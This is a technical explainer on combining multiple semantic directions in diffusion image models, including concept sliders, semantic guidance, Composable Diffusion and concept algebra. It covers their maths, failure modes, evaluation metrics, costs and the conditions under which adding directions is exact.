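# Composing multiple concept sliders and semantic directions in diffusion image models

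## Diffusion models, directions and what can go wrong when they are combined

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are two well-known families of these models. Users control both mainly through text prompts, but prompts are imprecise. *SEGA* (2023), a paper on steering image generation, notes that small changes to the wording often lead to an entirely different image. Researchers have therefore built directions, which are changes to a model's weights, noise prediction or activations meant to alter one attribute, such as age, a smile or a painting style. Users can make a direction stronger or weaker. Concept sliders, semantic guidance and concept algebra are three ways of making directions.

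Image edits often need more than one direction. For example, someone editing a portrait may want the sitter older, smiling and wearing glasses, all in watercolour, which takes four directions in the same generation. How the model works and where the directions enter it determine how many can be combined before the edits interfere with one another or the image loses coherence.

### Denoising and the score

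Training starts from real images. The procedure takes an image $x$, draws random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$z = a\,x + \sigma\,\varepsilon$$

At a low noise level, $a$ is close to 1 and $\sigma$ is close to 0, and at a high noise level the values are reversed. The network receives the noisy image $z$, the noise level and the prompt, and outputs an estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise, over many images and all noise levels. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

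Generation reverses the noising process, starting from pure noise. At each step the model predicts the noise in the current image, a sampling rule removes some of it, and the result goes into the next step. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. An edit applied from the first step can therefore rearrange the whole scene, while one applied only in late steps can change little besides detail.

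The noise prediction has a second meaning, and most of the theory of combining edits rests on it. Under squared error the best possible guess is the average noise given the noisy image, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid z] = -\sigma\,\nabla_z \log p(z).$$

The gradient on the right is the score. It points in the direction that raises the noisy image's probability fastest, so removing predicted noise moves the image toward higher probability. Suppose a user wants images that are probable as portraits, as pictures of old people and as pictures of smiling people. Multiplying those three probabilities corresponds to adding their scores, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Addition is therefore the natural thing to try, but it gives the right answer only when the attributes are related in certain ways.

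The identity holds for an ideal predictor. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that a real network is unconstrained, so its output need not be the gradient of any probability function.

Many newer models, including FLUX, use flow matching, which means they predict a velocity that carries noise towards an image. This is closely related to predicting noise. In the notation of *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026), the velocity is $u = \varepsilon - x$, and when $a + \sigma = 1$ a noise prediction converts to a velocity by $\hat u = (\hat\varepsilon - z)/a$. If two noise predictions for the same noisy image differ by $\Delta$, the corresponding velocities differ by $\Delta/a$. A method that adds differences of noise predictions can therefore run on a velocity model after rescaling. The algebra doesn't establish whether a large stack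 behaves equally well on both kinds of model, so that has to be tested empirically.

### Guidance: the simplest direction

Most text-to-image systems strengthen the effect of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced. During training they drop the conditioning label at random, so that one network learns both a conditional prediction $\hat\varepsilon(z, y)$ for the prompt $y$ and an unconditional one, $\hat\varepsilon(z)$. Generation then uses

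$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\hat\varepsilon(z, y) - w\,\hat\varepsilon(z).$$

*SEGA* writes the same thing as $\hat\varepsilon(z) + s\,[\hat\varepsilon(z,y) - \hat\varepsilon(z)]$, with $s = 1 + w$. This form makes the direction explicit. The bracketed term is the change that the prompt makes to the noise prediction, and guidance multiplies that change by $s$.

With exact scores, Bayes' rule makes the bracket equal to $-\sigma\,\nabla_z \log p(y \mid z)$, so following it makes the prompt a more probable description of the image. Raising $w$ increases fidelity but reduces diversity. In a toy example with three clusters of points, one for each class, Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance pushes the clusters apart and concentrates most of each one in a smaller region. So even one direction, if strong enough, changes the shape of the output distribution as well as the label. With learned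 predictions instead of exact scores, the bracket is generally not the gradient of any classifier, so following it is no longer guaranteed to make the prompt more probable.

### Where a direction can enter

Guidance acts on the noise prediction, and anything else that adds a vector there, at each step, acts in the same place. The model's weights offer another entry point. A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to

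$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and the dimension they share, the rank, is small. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million entries, while an adapter of rank 4 has 8,000. The strength $\alpha$ stays adjustable at generation time, and a negative value reverses the edit. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train such adapters so that each one controls a single attribute.

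Stacking adapters means adding their matrices. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) keep several adapters in one file and sum the terms $\alpha_i B_i A_i$ in each layer that the adapters modify. The weight changes add exactly, but their effects on the output generally do not, because each layer takes its input from the layers before it. For example, an adapter for smiles in the tenth layer works on activations that an adapter for age has already altered in the ninth.

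Directions can also go into the text embedding, the list of vectors into which a text encoder turns the prompt. *SEGA* describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues that mixes text embeddings, which requires a separate optimisation for every prompt and target attribute. The last place is the network's internal activations. Kwon and colleagues, in work that *SEGA* also discusses, changed the bottleneck of the U-Net, the narrow middle of the network inside the earlier Stable Diffusion models. Each new edit took minutes of training. Of the four, this is the most similar to adding a steering vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour.

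### Four failures

The failures of a stack are worth keeping apart, because the cure for one can bring on another.

Interference is a change in one attribute caused by a direction meant for another. Age is the standard example. Gandikota and colleagues tested Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that works through the model's attention layers, by adding the word "old" to "picture of person". Over 2,500 images, this single edit changed the person's apparent race or gender at a rate of 0.33. When directions are stacked, each one can disturb the attributes meant for the others, so 50 directions can interfere in 2,450 ways.

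A requested attribute can also fail to appear. In a test of ten facial attributes, one at a time, raters found the attribute that *SEGA* had tried to add in 95% of images on average, but baldness in only 82%. Long hair often fills a large part of a portrait, so removing it takes a bigger change than the chosen strength could produce. When several directions are combined, an attribute may also fail to appear because another direction counteracts it.

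An edit can also lose the original subject or layout. If a user appends a painting style to the prompt "a house at a lake" and generates again from the same starting noise, the new picture may be good, but the composition has changed and it is no longer the picture the user wanted to restyle. Because generation runs from coarse to fine, one possible remedy is to leave the edit off for the first steps. Gandikota and colleagues do this with their adapters and find that it preserves structure but weakens the edit. Protecting the layout this way therefore makes a missing attribute more likely.

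Quality collapse is the loss of coherence or realism when the total edit is too large or takes the model outside what it has learned. Ho and Salimans cite a simple example in which multiplying a diffusion model's scores by a constant produces blurry, low-quality samples, even though this changes only the size of the vector and adds no new attribute. Guidance scales only the difference between two predictions, which is partly why it can improve images when scaling the whole score makes them worse. Quality can collapse while the layout survives, as when the lake picture still shows the same house but the painting is smeared. If the painting is sharp but shows a different house, it has lost the layout instead.

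### What geometry alone implies

Some of these failures have a simple counterpart in the arithmetic of vectors. Suppose a stack consists of $k$ directions, each a vector of length 1, and suppose every pair of them has the same cosine $c$. A cosine of 0 means that two vectors are at right angles, and a cosine of 1 means that they coincide. Add all $k$ together. Along any one of the original vectors, the sum has a component of

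$$1 + (k-1)\,c,$$

the 1 from the vector itself and $c$ from each of the others. The squared length of the sum collects $k$ products of a vector with itself and $k(k-1)$ products of different vectors, so the length is

$$\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,c}.$$

| Directions in the stack | Component along each, c = 0 | Length, c = 0 | Component along each, c = 0.05 | Length, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
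| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.45 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 7.1 | 3.45 | 13.1 |

The largest stack that Gandikota and colleagues show has fifty sliders. If fifty directions of equal length are exactly perpendicular, each attribute gets the same push it would get alone, but the total edit is about seven times as long as any single one. The risk of collapse can therefore grow even without interference. If every pair of directions instead has a cosine of 0.05, they are still nearly perpendicular, at about 87 degrees. This overlap hardly matters when only two are combined, but with fifty it more than triples the push along every direction and nearly doubles the total length, so a test on pairs can miss a problem that appears only in a large stack.

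Negative overlap weakens the edits instead. At $c = -0.01$ and $k = 50$, each component drops to 0.51, so about half of every requested edit cancels out. Real stacks presumably contain overlaps of both signs. If each overlap were +0.05 or −0.05 at random, the 49 acting on a given direction would typically add up to about 0.35 in magnitude, far less than the 2.45 they reach when all are +0.05. A bias shared among the directions, such as a tendency to make every face look more like a studio portrait, is therefore worse than overlaps of the same size with random signs.

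The obvious way to guard against collapse is to reduce the strength of every direction. To bring the combined length of fifty perpendicular directions back to 1, a user must cut each to about 0.14 of its normal strength, and many attributes may not show at that level.

This geometry does not by itself predict how the images will change, because the network that turns the vectors into a picture is nonlinear. Even a single slider's effect is not proportional to its setting. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, find that existing sliders have stretches where nothing visible happens, short intervals where the image changes abruptly, and places where a stronger setting partly undoes the edit. Equal coefficients also do not produce equal effects, although the assumption of unit vectors would suggest that they do. When Chen and colleagues gave the same preview-scaled coefficient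 to every adapter in a set, the resulting image changes varied 63-fold in size. A cosine between two weight changes, or between two noise-prediction differences at one step, is therefore at best a warning sign.

### Three image metrics

Since the vectors cannot settle the matter, researchers measure the pictures, and much of the evidence on stacks comes in three automated scores.

CLIP score change measures how much closer the edited image is to a description of the edit than the original was, using CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in a common space. It indicates whether the attribute appeared, but gives little information about how it appeared. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues call a close variant, which compares the direction of the image's movement in that space with that of the text, insensitive to whether an edit is localised or plausible.

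LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features of two images, position by position, in a pretrained vision network. Lower values mean the images are more similar. It gives one number for the whole difference and, as *CLPIPS* (2026) observes, does not separate colour, composition, content and style. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, note that the developers of LPIPS tuned it to human judgments of low-level distortions.

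DINO similarity is the cosine between two images' feature vectors from DINO, a vision network trained without labels. Higher values mean more similar images. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) contrasts it with LPIPS, which compares images position by position, whereas DINO similarity compares one summary vector per image, so a small local error can have almost no effect on the score.

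Such scores measure fairly well how much an image has changed. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues asked 15 people which of two edits had altered an image more. Learned perceptual distances, including LPIPS, correlated with the answers at 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.74 for plain pixel difference. But the amount of change is only part of what matters in a stack. In one of their examples, the instruction was to inflate a ball, but the ball stayed flat and a white patch on it turned red. DreamSim, the perceptual distance that had matched people's answers best, scored the red patch as progress.

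Detecting interference therefore requires measuring the particular attribute that should have stayed the same, while image quality has to be judged separately to detect collapse. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues include a quality score because an editor can do well on every other measure while degrading the image. A low DINO similarity can result from either a new scene or a broken one. Chen and colleagues saw it fall to between 0.35 and 0.39 when they trained adapters towards oversized changes, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for targets inside the natural range of variation. A high value can be just as misleading. Their text-trained lighting slider on FLUX scored 0.992, which indicates almost perfect preservation, but it had moved the lighting by only about one hundredth of its natural range.

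## How concept sliders, semantic guidance and concept algebra combine edits

All three methods start with the difference between two noise predictions for the same noisy image, which classifier-free guidance also uses. Concept sliders train that difference into the model's weights. Semantic guidance keeps only its largest components, and concept algebra uses several such differences to find the part of the prediction to replace. Composable Diffusion, an older method, adds the differences together, and the other three are easiest to understand as changes to it.

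### Composable Diffusion: adding scores

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, wanted a single image to satisfy several descriptions. Text-to-image models of the time often got the details of long prompts wrong, possibly because they squeezed the whole text into a vector of fixed size. Composable Diffusion instead gives each description $c_i$ its own noise prediction. It rests on a factorisation of the probability of an image $x$:

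$$p(x \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) \propto p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x \mid c_i)}{p(x)}.$$

Each ratio measures how much more probable the image becomes once description $c_i$ applies. The factorisation holds if the descriptions are independent of one another given the image. Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum, which the model can compute from its noise predictions:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \hat\varepsilon(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,[\hat\varepsilon(z,c_i) - \hat\varepsilon(z)].$$

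The weights $w_i$ set the strength of each description, and with only one description this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. At every denoising step, the algorithm makes one prediction without a prompt and one for each description. It adds the weighted differences between each description's prediction and the unprompted one to the unprompted prediction, then uses the result to remove noise. To exclude a concept, Liu and colleagues subtract its prediction from that of a concept they want to keep. They don't negate a concept on its own because the result is ill-defined. The opposite of "dark", for example, could be "bright" or random noise.

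The sum doesn't confine a description to one region or attribute. Given "a dog" and "the sky" as separate descriptions, the method produced a cloud in the shape of a dog. Given "a dog and the sky" as one prompt, the same base model produced a dog under the sky. The cloud is a reasonable mathematical solution because it is probable under both descriptions. In editing, however, this property causes interference, because the prediction for "old person" contains everything the model associates with that phrase, and the sum adds all of it. When Gandikota and colleagues combined "picture of person" with "old person", the person's apparent race or gender changed at a rate of 0.38, compared with 0.33 for Prompt-to-Prompt and 0.10 for their own age slider.

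### Concept sliders: an addition trained into the weights

The training target for a concept slider is also a sum of predictions, but the difference in it runs between two opposing prompts. Let the target concept $c_t$ be "person", with $c_+$ "old person" and $c_-$ "young person". The target is

$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{target}} = \hat\varepsilon(z,c_t) + \eta\,[\hat\varepsilon(z,c_+) - \hat\varepsilon(z,c_-)].$$

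This multiplies the model's distribution over pictures of people by $\left(p(c_+ \mid x)/p(c_- \mid x)\right)^{\eta}$, so pictures that look more old than young become more likely. Much of what the two prompts have in common, such as describing a person, cancels in the difference but would remain in a comparison with the empty prompt.

In each training step, the model with the adapter partly denoises random noise under the target prompt to produce a realistic noisy image. The frozen original model then makes the three predictions in the formula, and an update to the adapter reduces the gap between the adapted model's prediction for "person" and the target. After training, the user needs only the ordinary prompt, because the adapter reproduces the effect of the two opposing prompts.

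One pair of prompts can bring unwanted attributes along. If the model's typical old person and typical young person differ in race, the difference between the predictions includes a change of race. Gandikota and colleagues therefore name the attribute they want to protect in both prompts, as in "Asian old person" and "Asian young person". They do this for each item $p$ on a list $P$ of preserved concepts and add up the differences:

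$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{target}} = \hat\varepsilon(z,c_t) + \eta\sum_{p\in P}\left[\hat\varepsilon(z,(c_+,p)) - \hat\varepsilon(z,(c_-,p))\right].$$

Race is the same on both sides of each pair, so the difference should be mostly age. The formula protects only the attributes on the list, which someone has to write. Because the formula sums the differences instead of averaging them, a longer list also produces a larger target unless $\eta$ shrinks to compensate.

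Some attributes, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow, are hard to put into words. For these, Gandikota and colleagues use six to eight pairs of images, each with a "before" picture $A$ and an "after" picture $B$. They add noise $\varepsilon$ to both and minimise

$$\|\hat\varepsilon_{-}(z^{A}) - \varepsilon\|^2 + \|\hat\varepsilon_{+}(z^{B}) - \varepsilon\|^2,$$

where $\hat\varepsilon_-$ and $\hat\varepsilon_+$ are the model's predictions with the adapter at negative and positive strength. The same adapter has to help with the "after" pictures when it is positive and with the "before" pictures when it is negative. A feature present in both, such as the sitter's identity, pulls the adapter in opposite directions in the two terms and roughly cancels, so training picks up the contrast. Image pairs can also come from another generator. The same paper makes sliders from directions in StyleGAN,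 an earlier type of network for generating faces, and mixes them with text-trained sliders in one stack.

To combine sliders, the user chooses a strength $\alpha_k$ for each adapter, and every adapted layer uses the summed weights $W = W_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k B_k A_k$. Although each slider's training target is an exact sum of predictions, the stack does not compute the sum of those targets. Take two layers in a row and ignore the nonlinear operations between them. Suppose one slider changes the first layer's weights by $D_1$ and the second's by $D_2$, at strength $\alpha$, while another slider changes them by $E_1$ and $E_2$, at strength $\beta$. Together the layers apply

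$$(W_2 + \alpha D_2 + \beta E_2)(W_1 + \alpha D_1 + \beta E_1).$$

Multiplying this out gives the original product, the terms that each slider would produce alone, and an extra term, $\alpha\beta\,(D_2E_1 + E_2D_1)$, which appears only when both sliders are on. Each slider is trained alone, so training doesn't correct for this term. A stack of fifty sliders has 1,225 pairs, each of which adds such a term. Halving every strength roughly halves each slider's own effect but reduces the extra terms to a quarter, so a weak stack is closer than a strong one to the sum of its sliders' separate effects.

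Gandikota and colleagues protect the layout by starting the slider late, an approach taken from an earlier editing method called SDEdit. Timesteps in these models run from 1,000, which is pure noise, down to 0. The team held the slider's strength fixed and varied the switching point over 2,500 images. They found the best balance between preserving the layout and producing the edit when the adapters came on between timesteps 850 and 750. The original model therefore handles the first 15% to 25% of the process alone.

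*Text Slider* (Chiu, Fang and Chen, 2025) applies the same sum over preserved concepts to text embeddings and trains the adapter inside the text encoder instead of the image model. The resulting slider works on every image model that shares the encoder. *Text Slider* also leaves its adapters off until timestep 800.

### Semantic guidance: keeping only the largest components

Semantic guidance needs no training. The method in *SEGA* computes each edit afresh at every denoising step, as follows.

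1. Predict the noise without a prompt, with the main prompt $c_p$, and with a short edit prompt $c_e$ such as "glasses".
2. Take the difference $\psi = \hat\varepsilon(z,c_e) - \hat\varepsilon(z)$. To remove an attribute instead of adding it, flip the sign.
3. Sort the components of $\psi$ by absolute size and set all those below a chosen percentile $\lambda$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.95$, 5% of them survive.
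4. Multiply the survivors by a scale $s_e$. Values of 3 or 4 are enough for delicate changes, and many edits tolerate values above 20.
5. Add momentum, a running average of the guidance from earlier steps.
6. If the edit's warm-up period is over, add the result to the guided prediction.

For several edits, the algorithm does this separately for each one and adds the results. Writing $\gamma_i$ for what edit $i$ contributes after step 5, and $g_i$ for a weight that stays at zero during that edit's warm-up, the final prediction is

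$$\tilde\varepsilon = \hat\varepsilon(z) + s_g\,[\hat\varepsilon(z,c_p) - \hat\varepsilon(z)] + \sum_i g_i\,\gamma_i.$$

Without the threshold, the warm-up and the momentum, this is Composable Diffusion with the main prompt as one of the descriptions.

A warm-up delays an edit, just as switching a slider on late does. In *SEGA*, a warm-up of 15 steps or more mostly restricts an edit to details, while strong changes to the composition need a warm-up of around 5 steps. The best time to start an edit can also depend on the other edits in the stack. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) introduces two concepts at a chosen point in denoising, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and measures whether each one appears. For many pairs, such as a coat and snowy weather, the results closely follow those for each concept alone. However, "female" and "sketch"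 can be inserted later in the process together than either can alone. This is only indirect evidence about warm-ups, because the experiment changes the prompt partway instead of adding guidance vectors. Still, it suggests that settings tuned on single edits may not be the best for a stack.

Momentum strengthens components that receive guidance in the same direction over many steps. If $g$ is the thresholded and scaled difference and $\nu_t$ is the running average, the guidance is $\gamma_t = g + s_m\nu_t$, and the average updates as $\nu_{t+1} = \beta\nu_t + (1-\beta)\gamma_t$. If $g$ stayed constant, the guidance would approach $g/(1-s_m)$, so a momentum scale of 0.5 would eventually double the edit. The average also builds up during the warm-up, which lets a late edit start at greater strength. Because of momentum, a component that passed the threshold in earlier steps still receives some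 guidance after it drops below, so an edit can affect more components than the percentile alone would allow.

*SEGA* reports that 1% to 5% of the components are enough for most edits, and about 10% for a change of style across the whole picture. For a 512-pixel image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ noise values, so a 5% edit changes about 820 of them. If two edits picked their 5% at random, only one in twenty of the first edit's components would also belong to the second. Small selections should therefore limit overlap, at least in a small stack. The chance that a given component of one edit coincides with a component of at least one other edit grows with the number of edits $k$ as $1 - 0.95^{k-1}$:

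| Edits in the stack | Share of an edit's components that another edit also uses, at 5% each | The same, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 37% | 9% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

Each latent component corresponds to a position in the image, and real edits don't select components at random. In an example in the paper's appendix, the components selected for "glasses" cluster where the glasses appear. The edits for a hat and a beard should therefore overlap less than the table suggests. The edits for a smile and a beard probably overlap more, since both change the area around the mouth, and a style edit overlaps with every other edit.

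Even if edits selected completely separate components, their effects could still overlap. The threshold keeps the largest components, which are not necessarily the most specific to the concept. If the model associates old age with grey hair, the components that turn the hair grey can pass the threshold along with those that add wrinkles. The percentile also keeps the same share of components whether the difference is a strong signal or mostly noise. At the next step, the network processes the whole latent, so a change around the mouth can alter its predictions around the eyes. The paper acknowledges that its derivation comes with no guarantees, since learned predictions are not exact scores.

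*LEDITS++* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), which Brack led after SEGA, applies the idea to existing photographs. It too supports several simultaneous edits and uses implicit masks to restrict them to the relevant parts of the image.

### Concept algebra: replacing part of the score

Adding guidance leaves the original attribute in the prediction and relies on the added term to outweigh it. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) instead replace the original attribute. They look for the part of the score that encodes a concept, such as style, and overwrite only that part.

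Suppose the original prompt is "a portrait of a mathematician" and the user wants the portrait in the Fauvist style. The method starts from a set of prompts $x_0, \dots, x_k$ that differ only in style, such as "a portrait of a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a portrait of a mathematician in Impressionist style". Wang and colleagues used 28 styles, which they had ChatGPT list. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise for each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the prediction for $x_0$ from the others. Because the prompts share the same content, the differences should contain only style. The space they span is the estimated style subspace for that noisy image.

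Some of the 27 differences are nearly redundant, so the algorithm computes a singular value decomposition and keeps only as many of the leading directions as it needs to explain a chosen share of the variation. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the projection onto the subspace is $\Pi = QQ^{\top}$. The edited prediction is

$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{edit}} = (I - \Pi)\,\hat\varepsilon(z,x_{\text{orig}}) + \Pi\,\hat\varepsilon(z,x_{\text{new}}).$$

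The first term is the original prediction with its style removed, and the second is the style taken from the new prompt. Classifier-free guidance then strengthens the result as usual. The subspace depends on the noisy image, so the algorithm re-estimates it at every step. In the mathematician example, the first 20% of steps use only the original prompt to retain the content, much as the other two methods start their edits late.

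A few prompts can be enough because these subspaces are often small. Wang and colleagues prove that a concept with $L$ possible values has a subspace of at most $L - 1$ dimensions, so if sex is treated as having two values, the prompts "a man" and "a woman" suffice. When a concept is made up of simpler ones, its subspace has at most as many dimensions as theirs combined. If style consisted of five palettes, four kinds of brushstroke and three textures, there would be 60 possible styles, but the subspace would have at most $4 + 3 + 2 = 9$ dimensions. Both results assume causal separability, the condition that two concepts affect separable parts of the image.

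Overwriting allows some edits that are awkward with addition. Stable Diffusion almost always drew the mathematician as a man, but concept algebra produced both men and women when the new prompt for the sex subspace was "a person". When the researchers subtracted the prediction for "male" from "a portrait of a king", the king stayed male, but replacing the sex component with that of "female" changed the king's sex. Raters also preferred concept algebra to Composable Diffusion for putting subjects into styles rarely used for them.

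Another version of the concept algebra algorithm uses a mask instead of a subspace. It compares the predictions for two prompts and overwrites only the components where they clearly differ. This resembles semantic guidance, which also selects individual components from a difference of predictions but adds to them instead of replacing them.

### One example for all three operations

A prediction with three components is enough to show how adding, thresholding and projecting differ. Suppose the first component mostly affects the smile, the second mostly age, and the third the background. For simplicity, the unconditional prediction is $(0,0,0)$ and every strength is 1.

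The original prompt gives $(1,2,3)$. A prompt for a smiling face gives $(5,0,2)$, and one for an old face gives $(3,4,2)$. Both have 2 units in the background component, perhaps because the model associates such phrases with studio portraits. The old face also has 3 units in the smile component, so the two edits overlap. For the projections, assume that suitable pairs of contrasting prompts give a smile direction of $(1,0,0)$ and an age direction of $(0.6,0.8,0)$.

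| Operation | Smile component | Age component | Background component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Add both edits | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Keep each edit's largest component, then add | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Keep each edit's two largest components, then add | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Replace the smile, then age | 5.24 | 2.32 | 3 |
| Replace age, then the smile | 5 | 4.24 | 3 |

Plain addition keeps every component, so the background rises from 3 to 7 and the smile component receives 3 units from the age edit. Keeping only the largest component of each edit removes both problems. But it also removes part of the age edit, which was meant to mix the first two components, so that edit becomes weaker and changes direction. A looser threshold that keeps two components brings back the overlap in the smile component and some of the background.

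Projection leaves the background alone because neither direction includes it. To replace the smile, the algorithm removes the 1 in the first component and inserts the 5 from the smiling prompt, which gives $(5,2,3)$. For age, it measures this vector's extent along $(0.6,0.8,0)$, which is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4.6$. The prompt for an old face extends 5 units in that direction, so the algorithm adds the missing 0.4 units and reaches $(5.24, 2.32, 3)$. The age edit reaches its target but moves the smile slightly from its intended value of 5. If age goes first, the smile edit reaches exactly 5 but moves the extent along the age direction from its intended value of 5 to 6.39.

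### When the order matters

Because addition doesn't depend on order, users can list sliders in any sequence and get the same weights. The same holds for score differences and for semantic guidance, which applies its threshold to each edit before adding. Gandikota and colleagues show stacks growing one slider at a time, but each picture is a new generation with a longer sum, so adding the sliders in another order would give the same last picture. Edits can still interfere with each other in any order. In the example, the smile component gets 9 units whichever edit comes first, and 3 of them come from the age edit.

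If one edit starts at step 5 and another at step 15, swapping their starting steps can change the image, because the later edit is applied to a latent that the earlier one has already altered. Order also matters when someone edits a finished image and then runs the result through the model again.

With projections, order can matter even within a single step. Let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be the projections for two concepts, $s$ the original prediction, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the predictions for the two new prompts. Subtracting the result of making edit 2 first from the result of making edit 1 first gives

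$$\Pi_1\Pi_2\,(n_2 - s) - \Pi_2\Pi_1\,(n_1 - s).$$

If the subspaces are orthogonal, both products of projections are zero and the order of the edits makes no difference. If they share a direction and are otherwise orthogonal, the later edit sets the value along that direction, so the two orders give the same result only if both new prompts have the same value along it. If the subspaces meet at an angle, as in the example, the two orders generally give different results.

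A user could avoid the problem by solving for both edits at once, finding the smallest change that gives both directions their intended values. In the example, the answer is $(5, 2.5, 3)$, which doesn't depend on the order of the edits. The solution becomes unstable when two directions nearly coincide, because a slight disagreement between their intended values then requires a very large correction.

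### What another direction costs

Classifier-free guidance requires two noise predictions per step. The methods differ in how many more they add and how much work they need beforehand.

| Method | Training per edit | Predictions per step with $k$ edits |
|---|---|---|
| Composable Diffusion | none | $2 + k$ |
| Semantic guidance | none | $2 + k$ |
| Concept algebra, concepts with two values | none | up to $2 + 3k$ |
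| Concept algebra, one style edit with 28 styles | none | 31 |
| Concept sliders | about 20 to 55 minutes | 2 |

Some edits take more than one direction. To turn a king into a queen, *SEGA* subtracts "male" and adds "female". Semantic guidance can sometimes be reused across images, which avoids a new prediction for the concept. *SEGA* computed the guidance for "glasses" on one image and added it unchanged while generating others. This worked only with the same starting noise and a similar composition, and on three other images no glasses appeared.

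The time an extra prediction takes depends heavily on the model. *Concept Guidance* (2026), another training-free method that uses extra predictions, reports that one extra prediction per step adds 0.4 seconds to an image on PixArt-α, a small text-to-image model, and 12.4 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. At those rates, fifty semantic guidance edits would add 20 seconds to each image on the first model and more than ten minutes on the second. Concept algebra would take even longer, and Wang and colleagues themselves call manipulating whole score functions somewhat burdensome.

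Nearly all the extra computation for concept sliders happens during training. Chiu and colleagues measured 54 minutes of training and 9.6 GB of memory per slider on Stable Diffusion XL, and 21 minutes and 3.9 GB on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their own text-encoder version took 9 minutes. At 54 minutes each, fifty sliders for Stable Diffusion XL would take about 45 hours to train on one graphics card. Every preserved concept also adds two predictions to each training step, but none at generation time. After training, a user can merge the adapters into the model's weights, and the model then runs as fast with fifty sliders as with one. Merging is slightly more complicated when sliders are switched on late, because the early steps still need the original weights.

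*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) computes the slider target directly at each step instead of training an adapter to reproduce it. This avoids training but makes each image slower to generate, because every step takes three passes through the model, one for the ordinary prompt and one for each of the two opposing prompts. An image took 9.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds with a trained slider, which took 22 minutes to train. On these figures, training a slider saves time overall after about 440 images. In a stack, each further pair of opposing prompts would add two passes per step, so the break-even point for each slider would stay at roughly the same number of images.

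*Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts* (Sridhar and Vasconcelos, 2024) replaces the LoRA adapter with a learned text embedding, which reduces storage per concept from at least 8,922 KB to 3 KB. Fifty concepts would then take up 150 KB instead of about 446 MB. The paper also reports that the method runs 30% faster because it doesn't need to load and unload adapters.

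Other recent work avoids building a separate slider for each attribute. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one module for many attributes. *SliderEdit++* (2026) describes a related design for models that edit images according to written instructions. One shared adapter covers all the edits, but its strength varies with the position in the text. It has one strength at the words "add a smile", another at "make the hair curlier", and zero outside the instructions, so the user can set each edit separately in a single pass. Training suppresses a random subset of the instructions and compares the result with the base model's prediction for a prompt without them. The adapter therefore trains on combinations of edits, unlike separately trained sliders.

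## When adding directions is provably correct

Adding score differences gives exactly the right result when each attribute affects a separate part of the image. The proofs also require that these parts stay separate when noise is added, that the differences are measured from a suitable distribution, and that the scores are exact. Real attributes and models meet these conditions only approximately, and the failure of each condition causes a different problem.

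### Causal separability

Wang and colleagues state the basic condition for two concepts with values $c_1$ and $c_2$. An image $x$ is causally separable with respect to them if an invertible, differentiable function $g$ builds it from three parts:

$$x = g(x_1, x_2, \xi), \qquad p(x_1, x_2, \xi \mid c_1, c_2) = p(\xi)\,p(x_1 \mid c_1)\,p(x_2 \mid c_2).$$

The part $x_1$ depends only on the first concept, $x_2$ only on the second, and $\xi$ on neither. The parts don't have to be regions of the picture. A painting style can affect every pixel and still be separable from the content, as long as the style's contribution doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

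Species and sex fail this test. Features such as fur or a snout show the species regardless of sex, but no visual feature shows the sex regardless of species. For example, male deer have antlers and men do not. Concept algebra failed when Wang and colleagues tried it on this pair. Age and smiling probably have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a smile creases an old face more than a young one.

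If the condition holds, the probability of an image is a product of one factor for each part and a factor that accounts for $g$, which doesn't depend on either concept. The score is therefore a sum:

$$s(c_1, c_2) = s_1(c_1) + s_2(c_2) + s_0.$$

Now take a baseline with values $b_1$ and $b_2$ and change one concept at a time. Everything that stays the same cancels in each difference, so

$$s(c_1,c_2) = s(b_1,b_2) + [s(c_1,b_2) - s(b_1,b_2)] + [s(b_1,c_2) - s(b_1,b_2)].$$

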